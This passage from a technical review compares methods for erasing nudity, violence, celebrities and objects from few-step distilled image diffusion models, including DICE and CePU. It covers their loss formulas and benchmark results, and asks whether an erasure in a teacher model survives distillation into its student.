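or 0.51 for 50 steps, 0.625 for four and 1 for a single step. The shift for large pictures, which moves σ = 0.5 to 0.75, raises the levels of a four-step run from 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.5.

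ESD trains on latents from such runs, so Ziv and Sharif suspect that its training concentrates on the noise levels where a student is hardest to edit. The bias is modest with four unshifted steps and becomes severe only with fewer steps or a strong shift. Avoiding high noise altogether wouldn't solve the problem, because the high-noise steps determine whether an object or a naked body appears in the picture.

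Ziv and Sharif compared on-policy and re-noised latents within their own erasure method. As they expected, on-policy latents lowered image quality on all three students. But on-policy latents also removed more nudity than re-noised ones on SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX SCFM, and less on FLUX schnell. The choice of latents therefore explains damage to the images better than incomplete removal.

For consistency models, the two kinds of latents are almost the same. The sampler adds fresh noise between steps, so its on-policy latents after the first step are re-noised images.

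### Settling on a picture in one step

Gandikota and Bau studied how early SDXL and its distilled versions fix the content of a picture. At each step, they calculated the finished image implied by the current noise prediction and measured how much it differed from the final image. Across 10,000 captions, the distilled models fixed most of the layout in one step, while SDXL took about 30% of its steps. Patel and colleagues found the same pattern in DreamShaper 8 and its consistency version.

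A many-step model can also drop part of a picture during sampling. When Gandikota and Bau prompted SDXL for a dog and a cat on a sofa, the image predicted at an intermediate step contained a cat's face, but the final picture showed only the dog. An erased many-step model can therefore steer away from an unwanted concept over several steps before the layout is fixed. A student that fixes the layout in one step has to avoid the concept immediately, at the noise level where its concept direction is most distorted.

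Gandikota and Bau then tested what the first step does by running it with SDXL and the remaining steps with SDXL-DMD2, a distilled version of SDXL. This raised the average perceptual distance between images generated from the same prompt from 0.264, for SDXL-DMD2 alone, to 0.350, slightly above SDXL's own 0.337. Simply leaving out the distilled model's first step also made its images more varied. The first step therefore causes much of the loss of variety in distilled models.

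This doesn't show that the first step also causes erasure to fail. A similar swap could test that by having an erased SDXL take the first step and an unedited student finish the picture. If the concept didn't appear, the failure would come from the student's first step. The existing evidence is weak. Cutting an erased FLUX dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its unsafe rate only slightly, but if FLUX dev resembles SDXL, a 16-step run still uses about five steps to set the layout.

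Early commitment might even help with erasure. To erase a concept from a one-step model, a developer has to change its predictions at only one noise level, provided the training target at that level is good.

### The output formula of consistency models

Patel and colleagues propose an explanation based on how consistency models compute their output. In classical diffusion, the noisy latent is

z = √α·x + √(1 − α)·n

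where α falls from 1 to nearly 0 as the noise increases. The model's noise estimate ε(z) implies the picture

x̂ = [z − √(1 − α)·ε(z)] / √α

Subtracting this from x, with z written out, gives Patel and colleagues' lemma:

‖x − x̂‖² = (1 − α)/α · ‖n − ε(z)‖²

The error in the picture is a fixed multiple of the error in the noise, so reducing one at a given noise level also reduces the other. But a latent consistency model doesn't return x̂. It returns

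f(z) = skip(t)·z + out(t)·x̂

where t is the timestep, which runs from 0 for a clean image to 999. The two coefficients ensure that the model returns a clean image unchanged, which requires skip(0) = 1 and out(0) = 0. The lemma applies to f only if skip(t) = 0 and out(t) = 1. Otherwise, Patel and colleagues argue, a loss based on noise errors no longer tracks the picture that the model produces.

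The argument is formally correct, but the effect is tiny. The documentation of Bumblebee, a software library that can run these models, gives the formulas from the original code. With the default values listed in Hex's *lcm scheduler*, the library's source code, they are

skip(t) = 0.25 / [(10t)² + 0.25]

out(t) = 10t / √[(10t)² + 0.25]

| Timestep t | skip(t) | out(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
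| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.9988 |
| 20 | 0.000006 | 0.999997 |
| 250 | 0.00000004 | almost exactly 1 |

The last of four equal steps starts at about t = 250, where the coefficients differ from 0 and 1 by far less than the network's error. The lemma therefore holds almost exactly at every timestep where the model runs.

The formula wouldn't affect ESD in any case, because ESD's target converts exactly from noise to f for the same reason it converts from noise to velocity. Only the weight on each noise level changes.

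Patel and colleagues developed their argument about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of images. It lowers the model's noise error on the harmless image and raises it on the unwanted one, relative to a frozen copy of the model. They also object more broadly that, whatever the coefficients, neither the noise error nor the image error captures the behaviour that distillation taught the student. A slow model's error on a noisy picture indicates how well it can reconstruct that picture. A student that jumps to a finished image at high noise may have a large error just because it produced a different image. The flow-matching loss that EraseAnything uses to preserve other concepts has the same problem.

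Training SD-Turbo with either the noise error or the image error gave poor results in sample images. But SD-Turbo isn't a consistency model, so the output formula can't be the reason. Patel and colleagues' measurements also show that losses based on noise errors can remove a concept from a few-step model. Ordinary DPO cut nudity detections by 92% on DreamShaper-V8-LCM and 93% on SD-Turbo. But it wasn't selective, and when it removed Angelina Jolie completely from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, recognition of the other actors fell from 68% to 9%.

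### Which explanations fit which students

Of these explanations, only the rotation applies to FLUX SCFM. The model is no more sensitive than FLUX dev, and the higher guidance scale accounts for its longer concept direction. ESD still reduced nudity almost as much on this student as on its teacher.

The explanations fit adversarially trained students much better. SD3.5 Turbo has a distorted concept direction and greater sensitivity, and FLUX schnell does too, to the extent that FLUX dev is a fair comparison. Gandikota and Bau's results add early commitment as an explanation for SDXL Turbo. When any of these models is used with one step, on-policy training is limited to pure noise inputs.

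For consistency models, the evidence supports early commitment, and the output formula makes almost no difference. Neither Ziv and Sharif nor Patel and colleagues measured the concept direction or sensitivity of these models. Gandikota and Bau had difficulty training LoRAs on SDXL-LCM, but Patel and colleagues trained them on two smaller consistency models in about 15 minutes.

Ziv and Sharif describe their measurements as diagnostic and don't claim to have found the full cause. Distortion and sensitivity both increase across the three students, from FLUX SCFM to SD3.5 Turbo to FLUX schnell, while ESD's reduction in nudity falls from 74% to 53% to 24%. But three models would fall in a given order by chance one time in six, and because distortion and sensitivity rise together, these results can't separate their effects. EraseAnything doesn't follow this pattern, since it removed less nudity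 from SD3.5 Turbo than from FLUX schnell.

Only one experiment changed a suspected cause directly. It used guidance scale 1 when erasing concepts from FLUX dev and FLUX SCFM, and this made erasure worse. A stronger test would be to save copies of a model at several points during adversarial distillation and erase the same concept from each. Whether erasure weakened before or after the model became more sensitive would help separate the two explanations.

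## Methods built for few-step models: DICE and CePU

Two of the groups that tested older erasure methods on few-step models also designed new ones. Ziv and Sharif developed DICE (Distillation-Integrated Concept Erasure), and Patel and colleagues developed CePU (Consistency-enforced Preference-driven Unlearning). Both methods train a LoRA on the finished student, so a developer needs neither the teacher nor a second round of distillation. DICE keeps ESD's negative-guidance target but changes the latents and the protection against damage. CePU learns from pairs of images instead of using that target.

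### One training step of DICE

The loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

ESD term + λ₁·attention term + λ₂·stay-close term

The ESD term is the usual one for velocities, with η = 1. The attention term comes from EraseAnything and adds up how strongly the other tokens draw on the concept's word. The stay-close term compares the edited student v′ with a frozen copy v:

‖v′(z, c) − v(z, c)‖²

Ziv and Sharif keep the ESD term even though they found its concept direction distorted in few-step students. They expect its target to remain useful if training uses better latents, because erasing a concept and speeding up a model don't change the weights in opposite directions. The attention term adds a second erasure signal that doesn't depend on the concept direction.

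In each training step, the frozen student first generates a clean latent x for a prompt such as "a nude woman". The training program then draws a noise level σ uniformly between 0 and 1 and re-noises x to that level with Gaussian noise n to get the training latent z.

The frozen student predicts the velocity at z for both the concept prompt and the empty prompt, and the edited student predicts it for the concept prompt. The program computes the ESD and stay-close terms from these predictions, computes the attention term from the edited student's attention maps, and then updates the LoRA. The LoRA has rank 256 and covers the query, key, value and output projections for both text and image tokens. Training takes 100 updates, or about five minutes on one H100 GPU.

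DICE draws σ evenly, which puts less emphasis on high noise than using latents from a four-step run would. A quarter of the latents from such a run are pure noise, while only a tenth of DICE's latents lie above σ = 0.9. A four-step student runs at only four noise levels, so most of DICE's training takes place at levels the student doesn't use when generating images. The method therefore relies on the edit carrying over between neighbouring levels.

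### Why the stay-close term starts at zero

At the start of training, the edited student is identical to the frozen one, so the stay-close term and its gradient are both zero. The term takes effect only after the other two terms have changed the model.

The ordinary flow-matching loss, which EraseAnything uses for preservation, instead compares the prediction with n − x. Suppose only two equally likely pictures exist, represented by the numbers −1 and 1. At pure noise, the latent contains no information about which picture it came from. An ideal flow-matching model predicts their average, 0, and has a squared error of 1. A one-step student has to output one of the two pictures. It is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. Training the student on this loss would push it back towards the blurry average and undo part of its distillation.

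However, the stay-close term has an odd feature as printed. It uses the same prompt c as the ESD term, so the two terms pull the same prediction in opposite directions. Adding them gives, up to a constant and an overall factor, a single ESD loss with a smaller negative strength:

(η − λ₂) / (1 + λ₂)

For example, η = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5 would give a negative strength of one third. Ziv and Sharif don't give the value of λ₂. If their code follows the formula, the stay-close term limits how far the model moves on the concept prompt but doesn't directly protect any other prompt.

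### How well DICE erases nudity and violence

The table shows how often NudeNet flagged images as unsafe for the 1,000 explicit prompts, with four sampling steps. "Five tries" is the share of prompts for which at least one of five images was flagged.

| Student | Not erased | Best older method | DICE | DICE, five tries | HPSv2 before | HPSv2 after DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 0.323 | 0.150 (ESD) | 0.032 | 0.123 | 0.2874 | 0.2830 |
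| FLUX schnell | 0.235 | 0.161 (EraseAnything) | 0.046 | 0.170 | 0.2909 | 0.2887 |
| FLUX SCFM | 0.328 | 0.084 (ESD) | 0.053 | 0.189 | 0.2781 | 0.2774 |

DICE reduced the unsafe rate by 90% on SD3.5 Turbo, 81% on FLUX schnell and 84% on FLUX SCFM, with little loss of image quality. Both students with known teachers had lower unsafe rates after DICE than their teachers had after ESD (0.082 for SD3.5 Large and 0.057 for FLUX dev). But Ziv and Sharif didn't apply DICE to the teachers, so the lower rates may only mean that DICE is a stronger method than ESD at any number of steps.

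DICE's results are less favourable with the other detector, SD-Checker, which still flagged 43% of images from SD3.5 Turbo, 42% from FLUX SCFM and 27% from FLUX schnell after erasure. DICE reduced the number of flagged images by 35% to 52%. With five tries per prompt, ESD did slightly better than DICE on FLUX SCFM by this measure.

DICE's lead was also smaller on the milder I2P prompts. NudeNet flagged 1.2% of SD3.5 Turbo's images after DICE and 1.8% after ESD. On FLUX SCFM, both rates rounded to 1.8%, but ESD did slightly better on both detectors.

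DICE lowered image quality more when SD3.5 Turbo ran for a single step. The HPSv2 score fell from 0.2551 to 0.2425, lower than with any of the four older methods. Ziv and Sharif do not report unsafe rates for one-step generation, so DICE's effect on nudity in that setting is unknown.

For violence, DICE lowered the unsafe rate measured by Q16 from 56% to 22% on SD3.5 Turbo, from 60% to 32% on FLUX schnell and from 60% to 38% on FLUX SCFM. It beat every older method on all three models, but 48% to 67% of the prompts still produced at least one violent image in five tries.

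Deliberately optimised prompts still drew unsafe images from DICE-edited models in 12% to 50% of cases.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference suggested comparing DICE with newer methods designed for flow matching. GEM is one such method. The tests also don't cover concepts close to the erased one, such as swimwear or classical sculpture.

### What DICE's two changes contribute

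Ziv and Sharif tested their design by undoing one change at a time. One variant takes its latents from the student's own sampling run, and the other replaces the stay-close term with the flow-matching loss.

| Student | Version | NudeNet | SD-Checker | HPSv2, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | full DICE | 0.032 | 0.431 | 0.2830 |
| | on-policy latents | 0.027 | 0.234 | 0.2652 |
| | flow-matching loss | 0.125 | 0.527 | 0.2772 |
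| FLUX schnell | full DICE | 0.046 | 0.269 | 0.2887 |
| | on-policy latents | 0.080 | 0.279 | 0.2794 |
| | flow-matching loss | 0.103 | 0.385 | 0.2884 |
| FLUX SCFM | full DICE | 0.053 | 0.422 | 0.2774 |
| | on-policy latents | 0.013 | 0.174 | 0.2650 |
| | flow-matching loss | 0.060 | 0.453 | 0.2753 |

On-policy latents visibly damaged ordinary images. On SD3.5 Turbo, the extra loss in HPSv2 was more than half the unedited model's loss from going from four steps to one. The lower unsafe rates on SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX SCFM may also be partly illusory, because a detector can miss nudity in a badly drawn picture.

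These results don't prove that re-noised latents are better on those two students, because on-policy latents may just make the same settings act more strongly. If so, a lower η could have given the same balance as full DICE. The evidence for re-noising is clearest on FLUX schnell, where it gave both lower unsafe rates and better images.

Switching to the flow-matching loss nearly quadrupled the NudeNet rate on SD3.5 Turbo and more than doubled it on FLUX schnell, but hardly changed it on FLUX SCFM. This fits the explanation above, because FLUX SCFM remains closest to an ordinary flow-matching model.

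The stay-close term can't account for all of DICE's advantage over EraseAnything, though. Even with the flow-matching loss, DICE had an unsafe rate of 0.125 on SD3.5 Turbo, versus EraseAnything's 0.299. On FLUX SCFM, the rates were 0.060 and 0.163. DICE also uses different latents, drops the contrastive loss, and trains the value projections for text tokens, which EraseAnything doesn't train. Ziv and Sharif didn't test these differences together or remove the attention term.

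### CePU: learning from pairs of images

Patel and colleagues start from DPO, which compares an unwanted image x⁻ with a harmless one x⁺. The student generates x⁻ from a prompt such as "Angelina Jolie laughing outdoors". CePU then adds noise to x⁻, at 60% of the full noise schedule, and the student denoises it with "a woman" in place of the name. The result, x⁺, usually keeps the layout but shows someone else. CePU uses 64 such pairs to erase a celebrity and 800 to erase nudity.

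For each image, ordinary DPO mixes in noise n and compares the noise error of the edited model ε′ with that of the frozen model ε:

E(x) = ‖n − ε′(z, c⁻)‖² − ‖n − ε(z, c⁻)‖²

The prompt c⁻ names the unwanted concept, and DPO uses it for both images. The loss is

−log S( −β·[E(x⁺) − E(x⁻)] )

where S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because the loss measures both errors under the unwanted prompt, the model gradually learns to respond to "Angelina Jolie" as if the prompt asked for an unnamed woman.

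CePU keeps this structure but replaces the noise error, because a few-step student has learned to jump to a finished picture. Let f(z, c) be the finished picture that the frozen model predicts from latent z, and f′(z, c) the edited model's prediction. The program mixes one image with the same noise at two neighbouring timesteps, t and t − 20, on a scale of 1,000. It then measures how much the predicted picture changes between them:

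D(x) = ‖f′(z_t, c⁻) − f′(z_{t−20}, c⁻)‖² − ‖f(z_t, c⁻) − f(z_{t−20}, c⁻)‖²

The preference loss becomes

−log S( −β·[D(x⁺) − D(x⁻)] )

The harmless picture influences the model even though the formula never compares a prediction with it directly, because a consistency model returns a clean image unchanged. If each prediction matches the one at slightly lower noise, the harmless picture is passed up from one noise level to the next until the model also produces it from very noisy latents. For the unwanted picture, the loss increases the differences between predictions at neighbouring noise levels, so the picture is not passed up in this way.

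### What the surrogate leaves out

The derivation starts from the error in the finished picture. Between zero noise and timestep t, the prediction changes in a series of small jumps g₁, g₂, …, g_m. At zero noise the prediction equals the picture x, so

f(z_t) − x = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m

The preference that DPO should optimise depends on the squared length of this sum. (This assumes that the model's probability for a clean picture is a normal distribution centred on its prediction.) Multiplying out the square gives

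Σ ‖g_j‖² + 2·Σ g_j·g_k

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different jumps. A training step measures only one jump, so it can't estimate the products between jumps. CePU keeps the first sum and drops the second. A further inequality then lets the program train on one randomly chosen jump at a time instead of computing them all.

Patel and colleagues show with a counterexample that dropping this part can reverse the result. In their example there are two jumps, which are 1 and −1 for the edited model and 0 and 1 for the frozen model. The edited model's jumps cancel, so it reconstructs the picture perfectly, while the frozen model has a squared error of 1. The exact preference score is therefore +½, which favours the edited model. CePU instead adds up the squared jumps, which come to 2 for the edited model and 1 for the frozen one, and gives a score of −½.

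The two scores always have the same sign if the dropped part is smaller than the part that CePU keeps, but this condition may often fail. With steps of 20 timesteps, up to 50 jumps separate a clean image from pure noise. If they were all equal, the dropped products would make up 98% of the squared error. This needn't cause a problem, because when all jumps grow or shrink together, the same model is still better under both scores. But the loss has no general guarantee, and Patel and colleagues call it a heuristic whose value depends on the experiments.

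### The complete CePU algorithm

To protect other content, CePU adds a retention term with weight λ:

‖f′(z_t, c⁺) − f(z_{t−20}, c⁺)‖²

CePU's preservation term uses the harmless image and its harmless prompt c⁺. Unlike DICE's stay-close term, it compares predictions at two noise levels, so it is small but usually not zero at the start of training. It also trains on a prompt other than the one being erased, so it protects other content directly.

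One training step runs as follows:

1. Pick an image pair and a timestep t, and draw Gaussian noise for each image.
2. Mix each image with its noise at t and at t − 20.
3. Predict the finished pictures for the unwanted prompt with both the edited and the frozen model. Treat the edited model's prediction at t − 20 as fixed, so that training changes only the prediction at t.
4. Compute D for both images and, from these values, the preference loss.
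5. Compute the retention term with fresh noise, add it with weight λ, and update the LoRA.

Patel and colleagues train a rank-32 LoRA for 500 updates with four pairs each, which takes about 15 minutes on one A5000, a workstation GPU. They leave the cross-attention layers out of the LoRA to avoid tying the erasure to the exact wording of the training prompts. They set λ to 100 for celebrities and 10 for nudity and objects.

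### Celebrities

The table gives the percentage of images in which a face classifier recognised the right person. "Others" is the average for four other actors, none of whom appeared by name in CePU's training prompts. V8 and V7 are the two DreamShaper consistency models.

| Method | V8: Jolie | Others | V8: Pitt | Others | V7: Jolie | Others | V7: Pitt | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
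| Not erased | 61 | 68 | 58 | 68 | 80 | 69 | 63 | 69 |
| SAFREE | 0 | 45 | 9 | 55 | 2 | 43 | 5 | 54 |
| FADE | 0 | 23 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| SafetyDPO | 0 | 33 | 2 | 47 | 34 | 54 | 19 | 56 |
| CePU | 0 | 55 | 0 | 59 | 19 | 50 | 8 | 57 |

On V8, CePU removed both celebrities completely and preserved the other actors better than any of the older methods.

CePU's results on V7 are mixed. It left Jolie recognisable in 12 of 64 images. Lowering β from 1,000 to 500 reduced this to three, but recognition of the other actors also fell, to 43%. FADE preserved the other actors equally well and removed Jolie completely. For Pitt, CePU at β = 500 again performed almost the same as FADE. However, CePU changed images for prompts without a celebrity's name much less than FADE did, with an LPIPS distance of about 0.02 compared with 0.08.

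The choice of β also favors CePU in the comparison with SafetyDPO. The table uses β = 1,000 for CePU and 250 for SafetyDPO. Patel and colleagues combine removal and preservation into one score using the harmonic mean. For Jolie on V8, CePU scores 71 and SafetyDPO 49, but SafetyDPO would have scored 69 at β = 500. However, SafetyDPO left Jolie in 20% of the images at that setting, so CePU is still clearly better for a developer who needs complete removal.

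### Nudity

For nudity, the table gives detection counts and LPIPS distances from the same tests used for the older methods. DUO and PSO are other preference methods. DUO has its own preservation term, and PSO is meant for tuning few-step models, though not for erasure. CePU runs at β = 500 and the others at β = 100.

| Method | V8, detections | LPIPS | V7, detections | LPIPS | SD-Turbo, detections | LPIPS |
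|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not erased | 3,120 | 0 | 2,554 | 0 | 876 | 0 |
| DPO | 260 | 0.077 | 305 | 0.044 | 60 | 0.157 |
| DUO | 301 | 0.054 | 302 | 0.041 | 98 | 0.084 |
| PSO | 158 | 0.107 | 120 | 0.065 | 143 | 0.090 |
| SafetyDPO | 217 | 0.101 | 255 | 0.042 | 16 | 0.137 |
| CePU | 130 | 0.083 | 202 | 0.033 | 6 | 0.079 |

CePU worked best on SD-Turbo, where it removed over 99% of the detections and changed harmless images less than any other method in the table. On V8, it removed 96%. FADE removed slightly more on V8 but changed harmless images about five times as much.

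On V7, PSO left fewer detections than CePU but changed images more. At β = 250, however, CePU did slightly better than PSO on both measures, leaving 114 detections at a distance of 0.060. At β = 1,000, the setting that worked best for celebrities, CePU removed only 74% of the nudity from V7. A developer therefore has to tune β for each model and concept.

CePU differs from ordinary DPO in its consistency error and its retention term, and either could explain its better results. Comparing CePU with DUO partly separates the two effects, because DUO also has a retention term but still measures noise errors. On SD-Turbo, DUO changed harmless images about as much as CePU did but left 98 detections, compared with six for CePU. This suggests that the consistency error helps, although the two methods' retention terms differ.

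Surprisingly, the clearest gain came on SD-Turbo, which isn't a consistency model. Patel and colleagues conclude that their loss captures something common to few-step students, but the loss may work for reasons other than those in the derivation.

The CePU paper also used SD-Turbo to test the effect of the number of steps. It generated images for the I2P prompts with one, two and four steps, at several values of β, and plotted removal against the change in harmless images. CePU remained effective even with a single step.

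### Objects

An object has no obvious harmless counterpart: a picture without a church could show almost anything. For objects, CePU therefore leaves out the harmless half of the preference loss:

−log S( β·D(x⁻) )

This widens the gaps only for pictures of the unwanted object. The retention term uses separate pictures of objects the model should keep, so the program no longer needs matched pairs.

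On V8, CePU lowered recognition of the erased object from 64% to zero, averaged over ten kinds of object, while recognition of the other nine fell only from 62% to 61%. FADE had come close to these results. But CePU's retention pictures showed the same nine objects that the test measured, and preserving those is easier than preserving a concept the developer forgot to list.

In a harder test, Patel and colleagues erased the German shepherd and measured recognition of five similar dog breeds. The target disappeared completely, and average recognition of the other breeds fell from 79% to 78%, compared with 75% after FADE.

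### DICE and CePU compared

| | DICE | CePU |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer supplies | a concept prompt and the word to suppress | matched pairs of prompts, or objects to erase and keep |
| What the student must provide | prompted and null-prompt velocities, attention maps | predictions of the finished picture |
| Students tested | SD3.5 Turbo, FLUX schnell, FLUX SCFM | DreamShaper V7 and V8 consistency models, SD-Turbo |
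| Concepts tested | nudity, violence | celebrities, nudity, objects |
| Training | 100 updates, about 5 minutes on an H100 | 500 updates, about 15 minutes on an A5000 |

The two papers both use the I2P prompts, but they have no student model in common and neither tests the other's method. On these prompts, DICE reduced NudeNet's unsafe rate by 69% to 74%, and CePU reduced the number of detected body parts by 97% to 99%. These figures don't show that CePU is stronger, because DICE's is based on images and CePU's on body parts, and the students differ in how easily they lose a concept. Even the ESD-u variant of ESD removed 95% of the I2P detections from SD-Turbo, though it also made other images much worse.

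CePU uses neither a null-prompt prediction nor a concept direction, so it avoids one of the suspected causes of failure. DICE uses both and relies on better latents and an attention loss to compensate. Unlike CePU, however, DICE doesn't need a harmless alternative to the erased concept, which may be hard to specify for a concept such as violence.

In principle, CePU could also work on the velocity models for which Ziv and Sharif designed DICE. The finished picture that a velocity implies is z − σ·v, so the program could compute the gap between two neighbouring noise levels σ and σ′ as

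‖[z − σ·v′(z, c)] − [z′ − σ′·v′(z′, c)]‖²

where z and z′ contain the same image and noise. Trying this on FLUX schnell would show whether CePU's good results carry over to large adversarially trained transformers.

### One-step generators without text prompts

In *Unlearning for One-Step Generative Models via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, Choi, An and colleagues (2026) erase a class of images from a generator that turns noise into a picture in one pass. Optimal transport is the problem of finding the most efficient way to turn one probability distribution into another. The unbalanced version lets the result differ from the target distribution but penalises the difference. Here, training penalises images that resemble the unwanted class and also penalises the generator for departing from its original distribution. The total penalty is lowest when those images become members of the remaining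 classes.

The program recognises the unwanted class by its average feature vector, calculated from a few hundred example images. It needs no predictions at intermediate noise levels. A second network, trained alongside the generator, helps keep the new images realistic.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of one-step generator, consistency trajectory models (CTMs) and MeanFlow. On CIFAR-10, erasing cars, frogs or ships reduced the number of images from the unwanted class by an average of 86% for CTMs and 92% for MeanFlow. The average FID worsened from 4.6 to 7.0 for CTMs and from 8.0 to 19.5 for MeanFlow, while the older methods they adapted all averaged above 32. Erasing goldfish from a MeanFlow model trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels reduced the number of goldfish images by 85%.

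None of these generators takes a text prompt. A text-to-image version would need a way to recognise the unwanted concept in finished pictures, and one average feature vector may describe goldfish much better than it describes nudity.

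## Does erasing the teacher carry over to the student?

DICE and CePU edit the student after distillation, so a developer who offers several fast versions of a model has to erase the concept from each one. A single edit to the teacher before distillation would be enough if every student stayed free of the concept. The erasure carried over completely in one test of this approach, but in the other the student was less safe than its erased teacher.

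### What a student learns from

A student usually starts as a copy of the teacher's weights, so it inherits whatever the erasure left in them. Erasure may remove a model's ability to generate a concept, or it may only stop the usual prompts from producing it. Adversarial prompts still bring concepts back in many erased models, so those models haven't fully lost the ability. A student copied from such a model inherits both the ability and the suppression, and distillation could weaken the suppression while leaving the ability intact. A student with random starting weights couldn't inherit a hidden ability, but training it would take far more compute.

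The student also learns from the teacher's outputs. If an erased teacher generates a clothed person for "a nude woman", that output becomes the student's target. Guidance can strengthen this effect. After ESD, an ordinary teacher's guided prediction for the concept is the null-prompt prediction minus η·ω·δ, so a student trained to match guided predictions learns the amplified avoidance. But the student is trained on this target only if the distillation prompts mention or imply the concept.

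An experiment in *Score Forgetting Distillation* suggests that a student can learn some avoidance of inappropriate content from its teacher's outputs alone. The paper compares two one-step students of Stable Diffusion. The first was distilled with ordinary guidance, and 26.9% of its images for the I2P prompts were inappropriate. For the second, explicit keywords replaced the null prompt during distillation, so that guidance steered the targets away from nudity, and the rate fell to 21.0%. The CLIP score was 31.2 for both. The teacher's weights were the same each time, so the second student must have learned the avoidance from the targets.

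The training images affect the student less directly. In consistency distillation and SCFM, the training program mixes images with noise to make the latents the student trains on, and the teacher supplies the targets. If a developer filters out explicit images and their captions, the student isn't trained to draw nudity. It also isn't trained on the prompts for which the erased teacher behaves differently from the original.

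In adversarial distillation, the discriminator could reintroduce the concept. If the real images used in ADD show it, the discriminator can more easily distinguish the student's images from real ones when the student always leaves the concept out, so training rewards the student for generating it again. LADD should carry less of this risk, because the teacher generates the training examples and an erased teacher would rarely generate the concept. Neither paper tests erasure before adversarial distillation.

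### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Patel and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DUO, a preference method they used as a baseline for CePU, then distilled the result into a latent consistency model. For comparison, they distilled the unedited model the same way, then applied CePU to the student. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts.

| Model | Detections | CLIP score |
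|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 291 | 31.66 |
| SD 1.5 after DUO | 21 | 31.27 |
| Student of the erased teacher | 20 | 30.26 |
| Student of the unedited teacher | 290 | 30.24 |
| The same student after CePU | 19 | 30.23 |

The erasure carried over in full. The body parts detected also hardly changed. Detections of exposed breasts went from 19 to 17, and detections of exposed buttocks from 0 to 1. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that either order is better.

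DUO lowered the teacher's CLIP score by 0.4, but the two students scored the same before CePU. Distillation lowered the score by up to 1.4 points, which may have hidden the damage caused by erasure.

Distillation also barely changed the unedited model's nudity detections, so it seems to preserve the teacher's rate of nudity, whether high or low. A distillation that makes an unedited model less safe might well do the same to an erased one.

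The distillation took about 24 hours on four A5000 GPUs, or 96 GPU-hours, while CePU took 15 minutes on one, so the distillation used almost 400 times as much GPU time. Patel and colleagues cite a larger distillation that ran for 36 hours on 72 A100 GPUs. A developer who plans to distil the model anyway needs extra compute only for the erasure, but has to repeat the distillation if someone asks for another concept to be removed after the student is finished.

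The comparison used only the fairly mild I2P prompts. Adversarial prompts would have tested whether the student of the erased teacher had lost the concept or could still generate it.

### FLUX dev

Ziv and Sharif erased nudity from FLUX dev with EraseAnything and then distilled the erased model with SCFM. NudeNet detected nudity in 8.2% of the images the erased teacher generated from their explicit prompts, and the student was less safe than the teacher. They did not repeat the experiment with SD3.5 Large because ADD required too much compute.

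Without any erasure, distillation with SCFM raised the rate from 25.6% to 32.8%, a factor of 1.28. The same factor would raise the erased teacher's rate from 8.2% to 10.5%. A student with a rate of about 10% would therefore have kept the whole benefit of the erasure, and only a clearly higher rate would show that distillation had undone part of it.

Part of the increase may come from the student's sampling settings. FLUX SCFM takes four steps, and erased FLUX dev already becomes less safe when it runs for 16 steps instead of 50. EraseAnything also trained at a guidance scale of 3.5, while the student runs at 5. If the edit is the same fixed shift at every scale, the erased prediction lies 3.5·δ beyond the null-prompt output, on the side away from the concept, at scale 3.5, but only 2·δ beyond it at scale 5. Running the erased teacher at scale 5 would show how much of the increase appears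 without distillation.

### Why the two results may differ

The training images could be one reason. For SCFM, Ziv and Sharif used LAION-Pop, a collection of popular web images, each scored for how likely it is to be explicit. They kept images with scores below 0.2, over 90% of the collection. Distillation ran through about 160,000 images, so the student trained for a long time with almost nothing to reinforce the erased teacher's response to requests for nudity. Patel and colleagues do not say which images they used for this experiment. If their captions included nudity, their student could have learned to avoid it directly from the teacher's outputs.

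Training on unrelated pictures can also weaken an erasure without working against it. On an unedited model, the gradients for speed and erasure are almost at right angles, which might suggest that distillation leaves an erasure alone. But erasure training moves the model towards a minimum of its loss, where the gradient vanishes. Near that minimum, a further change d to the weights alters the erasure loss by about

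½·dᵀ·H·d

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum this quantity is never negative, so a small further change raises the erasure loss or leaves it the same, whatever its direction. Real erasure runs are short and may stop well before the minimum, and DUO's erasure survived a full day of distillation. Distillation can therefore weaken an erasure, but it doesn't have to.

The erasure methods differ too. DUO cut its teacher's detections by 93%, while EraseAnything cut the rate of flagged images by 68%. EraseAnything also works partly by lowering attention to particular words. Patel and colleagues left the cross-attention layers out of DUO's LoRA, as they did for CePU. An erasure that depends less on wording may survive better when distillation changes how the model responds to text.

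The two experiments also used different base models, distillation methods and test prompts, so it isn't clear which of these explanations hold. A useful next test would be to distil the same erased FLUX dev twice, once with prompts for the erased concept and once without. If adding the prompts were enough to make the student as safe as its teacher, developers would have a simple remedy.

### Moving the erasure as a LoRA

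A developer can also train an erasure LoRA on the teacher and load it onto the finished student. Ziv and Sharif tried this with EraseAnything on both of their teacher-student pairs. Write W for the teacher's original weights, E for the erasure learned on the teacher, and S for the change that distillation makes. The three possible routes then give different students:

| Route | Student's weights |
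|---|---|
| Erase the teacher, then distil | W + E + S′ |
| Distil, then erase the student | W + S + E′ |
| Distil, then add the teacher's erasure | W + S + E |

S′ is the change that distillation makes when it starts from the erased teacher, and E′ is the erasure learned on the student.

None of the routes produced a student as safe as the erased teacher, but moving the LoRA came closest. If this holds for both pairs, moving the LoRA gave a NudeNet rate between that of the erased teacher and that of a student erased directly with EraseAnything. That range is 8.2% to 16.3% for FLUX SCFM and 14.8% to 29.9% for SD3.5 Turbo.

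Loading the teacher's LoRA and erasing the student directly both start from the same student, W + S. The erasure learned on the teacher worked better than the one learned on the student. This suggests that a concept can be erased from a few-step student, but that the student provides a poor training signal for doing so. The distorted concept direction measured in these students is consistent with this explanation.

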